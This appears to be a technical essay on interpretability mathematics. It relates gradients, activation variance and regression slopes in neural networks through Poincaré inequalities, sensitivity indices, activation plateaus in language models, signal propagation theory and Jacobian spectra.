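For a differentiable $f$, this means that the gradient is never longer than $L$. But the gradient can still swing from $L$ to $-L$ over a tiny distance. A curvature bound limits those swings:

$$\|\nabla f(h')-\nabla f(h)\|\le M\,\|h'-h\|.$$

The curvature bound is what makes a local slope informative. After a fraction $t$ of the way from $h$ to $h+\delta$, the gradient has changed by at most $Mt\|\delta\|$. Adding up these errors along the path limits the Taylor remainder $R$:

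$$|R|\le\int_0^1 Mt\,\|\delta\|^2\,dt=\tfrac12M\|\delta\|^2.$$

The same reasoning works for regression. For one unit with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, we can expand $f$ around $\mu$. The linear part contributes exactly $f'(\mu)$ to the regression slope. The remainder contributes at most $\tfrac12M\sigma\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 3 for a Gaussian and 9 for an exponential distribution. The average derivative is within $M\sigma$ of $f'(\mu)$. So if $M\sigma$ is small compared with the slope, the regression and the derivative agree, even if the unit's distribution isn't Gaussian.

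The condition depends on both the network and the data, because $\sigma$ measures how widely the activations spread. A network that is smooth enough for a dataset of near-identical prompts can be far too curved for a varied one. With several units, the regression also multiplies the remainder's covariances by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is large in directions where the activations barely vary, so a little curvature can produce a large spurious coefficient in those directions. ReLU networks have a Lipschitz bound but no curvature bound, because their gradient jumps at every kink.

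### What small gradients rule out

Without any curvature bound, gradients still limit how much the output can vary. For a vector $g$ of independent standard normal variables, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(g)\le\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(g)\|^2.$$

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts it in words: if a function has a small gradient, it has a small variance. To allow correlated activations, we can use a substitution that appears in Chatterjee (2007), *Fluctuations of eigenvalues and second order Poincaré inequalities*. Write $h=\bar h+Ag$ with $\Sigma=AA^\top$. The gradient with respect to $g$ is $A^\top\nabla f$, and its squared length is $\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f$, so

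$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(h)\le\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f\big].$$

The left side can be computed from recorded outputs alone. The right side combines the gradient with the activation covariance, so a large gradient contributes only in directions where the activations vary.

With a single standard normal unit we can see where the slack comes from. Any $f$ with finite variance is a sum of Hermite polynomials,

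$$f(h)=c_0+c_1h+c_2\,\frac{h^2-1}{\sqrt2}+c_3\,\frac{h^3-3h}{\sqrt6}+\dots,$$

whose terms are uncorrelated and, apart from their coefficients, have variance 1. Differentiating the $k$-th polynomial gives $\sqrt k$ times the one before it. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[f']=c_1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}f=c_1^2+c_2^2+c_3^2+\dots,\qquad \mathbb{E}[f'^2]=c_1^2+2c_2^2+3c_3^2+\dots$$

The variance lies between the square of the average derivative and the average of the squared derivative. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, give the corresponding two-sided bound for one normal input among many. The three quantities are equal only if $f$ is linear, and they can be very far apart:

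| $f(h)$ | Average derivative, squared | Variance of output | Mean squared derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3h$ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $h^3$ | 9 | 15 | 27 |
| $h^2$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $0.1\sin(100h)$ | about 0 | about 0.005 | about 50 |

### Gradients as a screening test

Engineers use this inequality to study slow computer simulations with many uncertain inputs. They want to know which inputs matter, and a standard answer is the total Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. For independent inputs, it is the share of the output variance that remains, on average, when every input except $i$ is fixed:

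$$S_i^{T}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid \text{all inputs except }i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}f}.$$

This index includes the effects that input $i$ has only in combination with others. Estimating it takes many runs of the simulation. The derivative-based alternative is $\nu_i=\mathbb{E}[(\partial f/\partial h_i)^2]$, and the two are related by

$$S_i^{T}\le\frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}f},$$

where $C_i$ depends only on the distribution of input $i$. It is $\sigma_i^2$ for a normal input and the squared width of the range divided by $\pi^2$ for a uniform one. The proof fixes the other inputs, applies a one-dimensional Poincaré inequality to input $i$, and then averages over the others.

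Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko proved the bound for uniform and normal inputs. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended it to a much wider class of continuous distributions. Later work tightened the bound. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, computed the best constants for distributions truncated to an interval, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) weights derivatives more heavily in some parts of the range than in others.

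Like attribution patching, this method is appealing because it takes little computation. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in a survey also called *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, reverse-mode differentiation, of which backpropagation is an example, gives all the derivatives at one point with at most four to six times the computation of running the model once. An engineer can therefore discard every input whose bound is below, say, 5%, without estimating any Sobol indices.

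The bound is much less useful for ranking the inputs that remain. Lamboni and colleagues tried it on a test function with 20 inputs, of which only the first 10 matter. Inputs 11 to 14 had true indices of at most 0.003 and bounds of at most 0.014, so the screening worked. But input 3 had a true index of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98, even though no index can exceed 1. Input 5 ranked second by its bound (1.53) but ninth by its true index (0.055). Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings are similar only for nearly linear models.

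A change of variables can also make the bound useless. Roustant and colleagues take $f=x_1+x_2$, where the inputs are independent standard normals. Each index is one half, and the bound is exact. If we describe each input by its percentile instead, the indices stay the same but the mean squared derivative becomes infinite, because near the ends of the scale a small change in percentile corresponds to a large change in $x$.

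Units in a layer are not independent, so Sobol indices do not apply directly. For jointly Gaussian units, a version of the bound still holds if $C_i$ is the variance of unit $i$ when the others are held fixed. For two units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, $C_i$ is 0.19.

### Large gradients prove little

The inequality guarantees that the output varies little when gradients are small, but it doesn't guarantee large variation when they are large. In the last row of the table, the output $0.1\sin(100h)$ stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Its derivative, $10\cos(100h)$, has a root-mean-square size of about 7. A ranking by gradient size would place this unit well above a unit with $f(h)=h$, whose output varies 14 times as much.

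The local slope also fails to predict the effect of interventions here. At $h=0$ the slope is 10, so the first-order estimate for raising the unit by 1 is a change of 10, but the actual change is $0.1\sin(100)\approx-0.05$. The function has a Lipschitz bound of $L=10$, but its curvature bound is $M=1{,}000$, so the Taylor error for a step of 1 could be as large as 500.

Limiting the curvature gives a partial converse, known as the Landau inequality. For a function on the whole real line,

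$$\sup|f'|^2\le2\,\sup|f|\,\sup|f''|.$$

To see why, suppose that $|f|\le B$ and $|f''|\le M$, and that the slope at some point is $s>0$. The slope falls at a rate of at most $M$ on either side of the point, so between $t$ below it and $t$ above it, $f$ rises by at least $2st-Mt^2$, which equals $s^2/M$ when $t=s/M$. But $f$ cannot rise by more than $2B$, so $s^2\le2BM$. For the sine, this bound on $s^2$ is $2\times0.1\times1{,}000=200$, and the true maximum is 100. If $|f''|$ were at most 1, an output confined to $\pm0.1$ could not have a slope above 0.45.

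So with a known curvature bound, a nearly constant output does imply small gradients. The catch is that the argument uses the values of $f$ all the way from $h-s/M$ to $h+s/M$, and recorded activations may not fill that interval. For standard normal data there is an averaged version that avoids suprema. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the Hermite coefficients gives

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[f'^2]\big)^2\le\mathrm{Var}f\;\big(\mathbb{E}[f''^2]+\mathbb{E}[f'^2]\big).$$

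For the sine, both sides are about 2,500, so here nearly all of the gap between gradient and variance comes from curvature.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The third row of the table, $f(h)=h^2$, is the earlier case in which the regression slope and the average derivative are both zero because positive and negative slopes cancel. This happens even though the curvature is only 2. So neither analysis detects that mean-ablating the unit lowers the output by 1 on average.

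Squaring the derivatives before averaging them prevents the cancellation and gives a mean squared derivative of 4. A regression on both $h$ and $h^2$ would also detect the dependence. So when a regression slope and an average derivative are both near zero, their agreement is weak evidence that the unit is unimportant.

### What the data never show

All of this assumes that the data reach the relevant activations. Suppose two units always have the same value, like units 1 and 2 in the three-unit network. Then $f(h)$ and $f(h)+c\,(h_1-h_2)$ give the same output on every actual input, for any $c$. The added term has no curvature, but it changes the gradient by $(c,-c)$. The Poincaré bound $\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f$ doesn't change, because $\Sigma$ is zero in that direction. Smoothness along the directions in which the data vary therefore doesn't constrain the gradient in other directions,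 though a global Lipschitz bound would limit it.

Even with a single unit, correlational and derivative-based analyses can disagree if the data has a gap. Roustant and colleagues consider a variable spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Let $f$ be 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The derivative is zero at every data point, but the output has a variance of 0.25, so no Poincaré inequality can hold.

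The function can do this without a sharp step, by climbing from 0 to 1 across the gap with a curvature of no more than 4. The regression slope is then 0.46 and the average derivative is 0, much as with the saturating $\tanh$ earlier. Patching in a value from the other interval changes the output by exactly 1, but a gradient at either end would not show any of this change.

### Flat regions in real transformers

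Language models behave rather like this last example. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, at the last position of 10-token texts. They rotated each activation towards random directions while keeping its length fixed, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new next-token predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its own length. Activations drawn at random from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them.

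Random directions might simply be ones that the model ignores. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved from one real activation towards another. They recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last position, and ran the rest of the model on the first prompt with

$$A+\alpha(B-A),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

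They then measured how far the final-layer activation had moved at 50 values of $\alpha$. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" was flat, jumped, and was flat again. The difference between the scores of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump also appeared in the model's output. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the curve was nearly straight.

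The argument from smoothness therefore seems to work between similar prompts and fail between dissimilar ones. On a plateau, the gradient multiplied by $B-A$ is far smaller than the change from patching in $B$. Attribution patching has the same problem, called saturation. A regression over both kinds of prompt would detect the difference between the two plateaus, whereas the average gradient would mostly reflect the slope within them.

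Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines. Patching after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve that still jumped near the middle. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

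The jump occurs even though nothing in these models is discontinuous. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, followed the curves through the layers of GPT-2 Large and found that each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary a little more. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, but holding constant the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, removed the plateaus entirely. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary.

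A network can be steep even if each of its layers has only a moderate slope. For example, let a layer compute $s(t)=1.5t-0.5t^3$ on the range from $-1$ to $1$. This function maps each endpoint to itself, and its slope is zero at the endpoints and 1.5 at $t=0$. Ten such layers composed together still have zero slope at the endpoints, but their slope at $t=0$ is $1.5^{10}\approx58$.

Newer models show plateaus too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found them in six models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-9B. Gemma is therefore no longer a clear exception. They rotated activations at an early layer, usually the second, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They measured this angle for each direction in a pair and for mixtures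 of the two, and summarised the results with an exponent $p$. If the model responded linearly and the two directions had unrelated effects, $p$ would be 2, meaning that a mixture crosses the threshold at the same rescaled size as either direction alone.

In Gemma-2-9B, random directions had a median $p$ of 2.02, and the directions of greatest variance, found by principal component analysis, had a median of 1.97. Difference-in-means directions for concepts such as gender or programming language had a median of 2.30. The pattern for concept directions held in all six models, but the effect is modest, because at $p=2.3$ an even mixture need only be about 5% larger than a pure direction to cross the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the pattern as error correction that preserves concepts and suppresses noise, though they accept that the model may instead be moving activations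 back towards the region that real inputs reach.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew a circle through two activations, ran its points through a few layers and measured how fast the output changed along the circle. They did this in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The output changed slowly near each real activation and much faster at a barrier between them. They then built artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These were also in a slow region, unlike the random activations in GPT-2, but pairs of them shared a single region with no barrier. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the speed at the activation itself did not distinguish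 them.

This is a problem for the Gaussian results. A Gaussian with the right $\Sigma$ has the same covariances as the real activations, and the output can respond about as strongly to a small perturbation, but the Gaussian lacks the barriers that separate real inputs from one another. The Poincaré inequality gives a partial test of whether a particular layer's activations are Gaussian. If $h$ includes everything that $f$ depends on, and the variance of the output exceeds $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f]$, then the activations cannot be Gaussian, and the output changes somewhere in a way that the gradients at the data points don't capture.

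## What follows if gradients are not allowed to explode?

Nobody imposes a curvature bound on a transformer, but training imposes a looser constraint. A deep network learns badly if its gradients grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer, so networks that train well tend to start with gradients of moderate size. Under some conditions, this implies that directions in which activations vary little have small effects on the output, but it does not imply that directions in which they vary a lot have large effects.

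### Products of Jacobians

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a deep network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers:

$$J=J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1,\qquad J_l=\frac{\partial h^l}{\partial h^{l-1}}.$$

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of these matrices, starting from the last layer. If each one lengthens the gradient by the same percentage, the gradient grows exponentially with the number of layers. But the amount of stretching also depends on the gradient's direction, so one layer can shrink what the next one stretches. The size of the product is therefore hard to predict for any particular network, but much easier to predict for a wide network with random weights.

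Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied fully connected layers of the form

$$h^l=W^l\phi(h^{l-1})+b^l,$$

where $h^l$ holds the values of the $N$ units before they pass through the nonlinearity $\phi$. The weights are random with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. In a wide layer, the values are approximately Gaussian across units, with an average square $q$ that usually settles within a few layers. One number then describes how a layer treats small changes:

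$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt q\,z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity.

The factor $\chi$ comes from passing a gradient $g$ with respect to $h^l$ back through one layer. Its entry for unit $j$ in the earlier layer is $\phi'(h_j)\sum_i W_{ij}g_i$. The weights are independent, so the expected square of this entry is $\phi'(h_j)^2\,\sigma_w^2\|g\|^2/N$, and summing over the $N$ units gives $\chi\|g\|^2$. This treats the weights as independent of $g$ and of the activations, which is an approximation. At $\chi=1.1$, fifty layers multiply the squared gradient norm by $1.1^{50}\approx117$, which makes the gradient about 11 times longer. At $\chi=0.9$, they multiply it by about 0.005, which makes the gradient about 14 times shorter.

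The same number, $\chi$, determines whether the activations for two similar inputs, $a$ and $b$, move closer together or further apart from layer to layer. Let $c=h^a\!\cdot h^b/(Nq)$ be the correlation between their activation vectors. The squared distance between the vectors is $2Nq(1-c)$. If the inputs are nearly identical, their difference is a small perturbation, so each layer multiplies $1-c$ by about $\chi$. This makes $\chi$ the slope, at $c=1$, of the map from the correlation in one layer to the correlation in the next. Nearby inputs drift apart if $\chi>1$, while all inputs eventually produce the same activations if $\chi<1$.

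This correlation is between one layer's responses to two inputs, whereas $\Sigma$ describes how two units vary together over many inputs. The two are easy to confuse, and they are connected only through the total. The average squared distance between the activations of two randomly chosen inputs is twice the trace of $\Sigma$, so

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=Nq\,(1-\bar c),$$

where $\bar c$ is the average correlation over pairs of inputs. So the theory predicts how much a layer varies in total, but it doesn't predict which units vary together. Over the random draw of weights, different units in a layer are uncorrelated whatever the value of $\chi$.

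### Why trainable networks stay near the boundary

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) confirmed that gradients grow or decay exponentially in random networks with 240 layers. They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They hypothesized that a network can learn only if differences between inputs reach the output. For $\chi<1$, these differences decay over a characteristic depth of $\xi=-1/\ln\chi$ layers, and networks with up to about $6\xi$ layers learned. This limit is about 57 layers at $\chi=0.9$ and about 600 at $\chi=0.99$. A similar limit applies when $\chi>1$, so very deep networks need $\chi$ close to 1.

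The theory covers untrained networks with bounded nonlinearities and no skip connections. Modern networks add skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang, 2017) found that these make gradients grow more slowly than exponentially, in many cases polynomially. Normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, have a more mixed record. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) found that without skip connections, batch normalisation causes gradients to explode at initialisation, although their range shrinks dramatically after one training step.

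Transformers usually combine skip connections with layer normalisation, and *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) explains why this combination is stable at initialisation. The variance $q$ of the residual stream grows roughly in proportion to depth. With layer normalisation before each component, an MLP layer multiplies the squared gradient by $1+a/q$ for some constant $a$. If a tanh-like function replaces the normalisation, the factor is closer to $1+a/\sqrt q$. For example, if the factors at layer $l$ are $1+1/l$ and $1+1/\sqrt l$, fifty layers multiply the squared gradient by 51 in the first case and by about 60,000 in the second.

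Even so, the raw size of a Jacobian can be misleading. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, prove that any trainable network can be rescaled so that its Jacobians grow exponentially while it makes the same predictions and trains equally well. This is the earlier rescaling trick, applied to whole layers. To measure relative sensitivity, which such rescaling doesn't change, they multiply the typical stretch of the Jacobian by the length of the activations going in and divide by the length of those coming out. By this measure, gradients still exploded in several random 50-layer networks with bounded or normalised activations.

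### From weight gradients to sensitivity

Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, whereas derivative analysis uses gradients with respect to activations. A simple identity connects them. Suppose the activations $h$ pass through a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $Wh$. On one example,

$$\nabla_W f=g\,h^\top,\qquad \|\nabla_W f\|=\|g\|\,\|h\|.$$

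A cap on the norm of the weight gradient also caps the sensitivity $g$, provided the incoming activations are not too small. If the norm of the weight gradient is at most 10 and $\|h\|=5$, then $\|g\|$ is at most 2. If $\|h\|=0.1$, $\|g\|$ could be as large as 100.

This proviso matters in practice. In *Myths about exploding gradients*, McGreivy varied the scale of the random initial weights in a five-layer ReLU network. The weight gradients stayed level across layers because growth in $g$ going backwards cancelled growth in $h$ going forwards. The bias gradients, which are just $g$, exploded or vanished. In a transformer, normalisation makes the proviso easier to meet by keeping the vectors that enter each component similar in length. But a transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so its weight gradient is a sum of products of $g$ and $h$, and large products can cancel.

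Training computes the gradient of the loss rather than of the output. With a squared error $\tfrac12(f-t)^2$ for target $t$, the loss gradient is $(f-t)\,g\,h^\top$, which is zero when the network fits the target perfectly, however sensitive the network is. We can therefore infer very little about $g$ from small gradients late in training.

The curvature of the loss gives more information. At a perfect fit, the second derivatives of the squared error with respect to all the weights $\theta$ reduce to $\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^\top$. If $T$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of the average of this matrix over the $n$ training examples, then

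$$T=\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2.$$

$T$ is small at a flat minimum, where changing the weights a little barely raises the loss. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, combined this with the identity for the first layer. The gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top g$, where $W_1$ is the first weight matrix, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,T.$$

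A flat minimum therefore limits how sensitive the output is to the input. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, cannot settle at sharp minima, so it tends to reach flat ones. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) proves that a version of $T$ is at most $2B/\eta$ at solutions where SGD is stable on average, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $B=20$ and $\eta=0.1$, the bound is 400. Ma and Ying found an effect in the same direction in a small network trained on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Larger learning rates and smaller batches led to smaller weight gradients and smaller input gradients, and the two were strongly correlated.

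Several assumptions limit what this shows about language models:

- The inequality assumes a squared error, a single output and a perfect fit. Language models use a different loss and choose among many tokens, and they cannot fit perfectly because the same text can continue in many ways.
- The bound becomes loose if $W_1$ is large or if any input is close to zero. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) keeps the input length in its own bounds because practitioners don't usually normalise inputs to a fixed length.
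- Everything must pass through $W_1$. This holds for the first layer, but at a hidden layer of a transformer the skip connection also carries $h$ past the weights, and the identity doesn't limit sensitivity along that route.

Rescaling is a problem here too. If we multiply the first-layer weights of a ReLU network by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the function stays the same. The first-layer gradients shrink tenfold, which exactly offsets the larger $W_1$, but the next layer's gradients grow tenfold and raise $T$. So a sharp minimum can compute the same smooth function as a flat one. Miyagawa removes this ambiguity by measuring flatness only along weight changes that affect the function, but then needs another assumption to link the new measure to the first-layer gradients.

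### What a cap on the gradient proves

Suppose that the gradient with respect to $h$ is never longer than $K$. Pick a direction $v$ of length 1, and let $t=v^\top(h-\bar h)$ be the deviation of the activations from their mean along it, with standard deviation $s$. Removing this deviation changes the output by at most $K|t|$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-f(h-tv))^2\big]\le K^2s^2.$$

The typical change from mean-ablating the direction is thus at most $Ks$, which is 0.02 for $K=2$ and $s=0.01$. Unlike the Poincaré inequality, this bound holds for any distribution of activations, but it requires the gradient cap to hold at every point on the line from $h$ to $h-tv$. Training does not guarantee this cap between real inputs, which is where the plateaus in language models had steep boundaries.

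Ablating a single low-variance direction therefore has little effect on the output, averaged over the data. But a layer can have thousands of such directions, and their variances add. If 4,000 perpendicular directions each have a standard deviation of 0.01, their combined standard deviation is about $0.01\times\sqrt{4000}\approx0.63$, so ablating all of them could change the output by up to $0.63K$. A researcher who keeps only the high-variance directions should check the effect of ablating all the others together.

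A direction with a small $s$ can also have a large effect on rare inputs. Suppose the activation along a direction is 10 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so its typical effect is at most about $0.1K$, but its effect on that one input could be almost $10K$. A feature that responds only to a rare kind of request could behave this way, and that request may be the one that matters for safety work.

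The converse fails because $K$ caps only the largest gradient over all directions, and many directions can have far smaller gradients. Unit 2 in the three-unit network has the same variance as unit 1 but no effect, and no upper limit on gradients could rule this out. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The directions that a Jacobian averaged over many contexts amplifies most may explain arbitrarily little or much of the activation variance.

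Variance may still be informative in practice. In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues found that perturbations along the directions of greatest variance had surprisingly large effects on later activations compared with perturbations along random directions. But the cap on gradients doesn't explain this, since the cap would also hold if the network ignored those directions.

### Stable size, unstable direction

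Gradients can also have a stable size and still be useless for predicting finite changes. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built random ReLU networks that take a single number as input and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and $2$. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input. With 24 layers and no skip connections, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one point gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

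A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over paths, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active on a given input, and a quarter are active on both of two given inputs. So in each layer, half the units that are active on the first input are inactive on the second. After $L$ layers, the gradients for the two inputs share only a fraction $1/2^L$ of their paths. With the usual weight variance of $2/N$, which gives $\chi=1$ for ReLU, the size of each gradient doesn't change with depth.

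In a residual network, the skip connection passes the gradient through unchanged for every input. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by $1+1=2$ and the covariance between the two gradients by $1+\tfrac12$, so it multiplies their correlation by $\tfrac34$. Batch normalisation slows this decay much further, especially if a factor $\beta$ scales down what each layer adds to the skip connection.

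| Network with $L$ layers | Variance of gradient | Correlation between gradients on two inputs | Correlation at $L=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1$ | $1/2^L$ | $8\times10^{-31}$ |
| Residual | $2^L$ | $(3/4)^L$ | $3\times10^{-13}$ |
| Residual with batch normalisation, $\beta=1$ | $L$ | about $1/\sqrt L$ | 0.1 |
| Residual with batch normalisation, $\beta=0.1$ | $1+0.01(L-1)$ | about $10/\sqrt L$ in very deep networks | 0.7 |

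The gradients of the plain network in the first row neither explode nor vanish, but they can still be poor estimates of the effect of a finite change. That effect is the average gradient along the path from $h$ to $h+\delta$, multiplied by $\delta$. Suppose the path crosses $n$ stretches with unrelated gradients of similar size. The gradient at the start then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt n$ with the average along the path, and is typically $\sqrt n$ times as large. With 100 stretches, the starting gradient correlates with the true effect at 0.1 and overstates its typical size tenfold. Shattering can also make the average derivative over examples close to zero, even when the gradient on every example is large.

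Training seems to require more than gradients of stable size. Schoenholz and colleagues separated the effect of gradient size from that of correlation by adding dropout, which disables randomly chosen units during training. With dropout, gradients can keep a stable size, but their correlation across inputs decays with depth. Disabling 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, roughly as the decay of correlation predicted. So a very deep network that trains well probably started with gradients that were somewhat correlated across inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease further during training, though their theory covers only the start.

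### The spectrum of a trained transformer

The factor $\chi$ averages over all directions. The singular values of a Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and gradients avoid exploding or vanishing if the average of their squares stays near 1. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) distinguishes this from dynamical isometry, a much stronger condition that requires every singular value to be near 1 and that ReLU networks cannot achieve. The average can also be computed for trained models, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) proposes doing so for individual components of a language model by dividing the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries by its width.

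*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measured the whole spectrum in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using activations from 1,000 Wikipedia passages. These trained models are far from dynamical isometry. In Llama, a layer's largest singular value was about 100 to 1,000 times its smallest in the middle of the network, and up to a million times its smallest in early and late layers.

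Multiplying the layers together concentrates the sensitivity further. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the product by its effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th squared singular value's share of the total. The effective rank is $k$ when $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It was 6.7 through all 32 layers of Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 through all 42 layers of Gemma. In OLMo, which also has 4,096 dimensions, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. The untrained network thus already concentrated its sensitivity about 13-fold, and training concentrated it about 8-fold more.

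If seven directions in Llama shared all the sensitivity equally, a perturbation in a random direction would typically have only about 4% of the effect of an equally large one in a leading direction. $Ks$ is therefore a very loose bound for most directions, and the network could be nearly insensitive to directions in which its activations vary a lot. But the other 4,089 directions can still matter, even with an effective rank of 7. A direction with a tenth of the leading singular value contributes only 1% as much to the sum of squared singular values, but it matters just as much on real data if the activations vary ten times as widely along it. Determining which directions matter on real data therefore requires $\Sigma$ as well as the singular values.

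The measurement also omits a large part of what a transformer does. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token at a time, so each token could attend only to itself. Their Jacobians therefore exclude effects from other positions and any change in attention weights.

They also measured the overlap between the 64 directions in which each layer's output responds most strongly to perturbations and the 64 directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. The overlap was at or near 0.016 in all three models, which is what random directions would give. So, at least for single tokens, a layer doesn't seem to preferentially amplify perturbations into the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive.

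## Does training bring activations and gradients into line?

A network with capped gradients can still ignore directions in which its activations vary widely. Training might prevent this, because the activations that pass through a layer help determine its weights. If training aligned activations and gradients closely enough, the directions of greatest variance would also be the directions of greatest sensitivity, and recorded activations would be enough to rank directions by sensitivity. Trained networks do show such a relationship, but it is often loose, and the ranking can sometimes reverse.

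### How activations shape the weights

Take a weight matrix $W$ that turns the activations $h_a$ of one layer into the values $h_b=Wh_a$ that enter the next. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one example, and write $g_a=-\nabla_{h_a}\ell$ and $g_b=-\nabla_{h_b}\ell$ for the negative gradients. By the chain rule, $g_a=W^\top g_b$. One step of SGD with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(g_b h_a^\top-\gamma W).$$

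The first term is the outer product of a gradient and an incoming activation, and the second is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Each row of the outer product is a multiple of $h_a$, so the rows of the learned part of $W$ are linear combinations of activations from training. The output's gradient with respect to $h_a$ is a linear combination of the rows of $W$. As Kang and colleagues point out, the gradient therefore lies in the span of past activations, apart from a contribution from what remains of the random initial weights.

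Suppose no training activation had a component along some direction $v$. The training data then never change $Wv$, and weight decay multiplies it by $1-\eta\gamma$ at each step. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=10^{-4}$, about 37% of the initial value remains after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, $Wv$ keeps its initial value, and the network's sensitivity along $v$ depends partly on the random initialisation.

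A direction with zero variance isn't necessarily empty in this sense. Unit 3 in the three-unit network always has the value 2, so it contributes to every weight update and can acquire a large outgoing weight. Neither this argument nor the identity for weight gradients covers a transformer's skip connection.

Nor does the argument fix how large the gradient is along the directions that activations do occupy. Suppose we train a linear output $w^\top h$ to match $y=h_1+h_2$, where the two units are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. We start from $w=0$ and use the average gradient of the squared error with $\eta=0.1$ and no weight decay. After $t$ steps,

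$$w=(1-0.6^t,\;1-0.9^t).$$

After one step, $w$ is $(0.4,0.1)$, which is proportional to the covariances of the units with $y$. After 10 steps it is about $(0.99,0.65)$, and it eventually converges to $(1,1)$. The covariance vector and the gradient point in the same direction at the start of training, but the angle between them grows as the fit improves, because the remaining errors keep increasing the weight on the low-variance unit.

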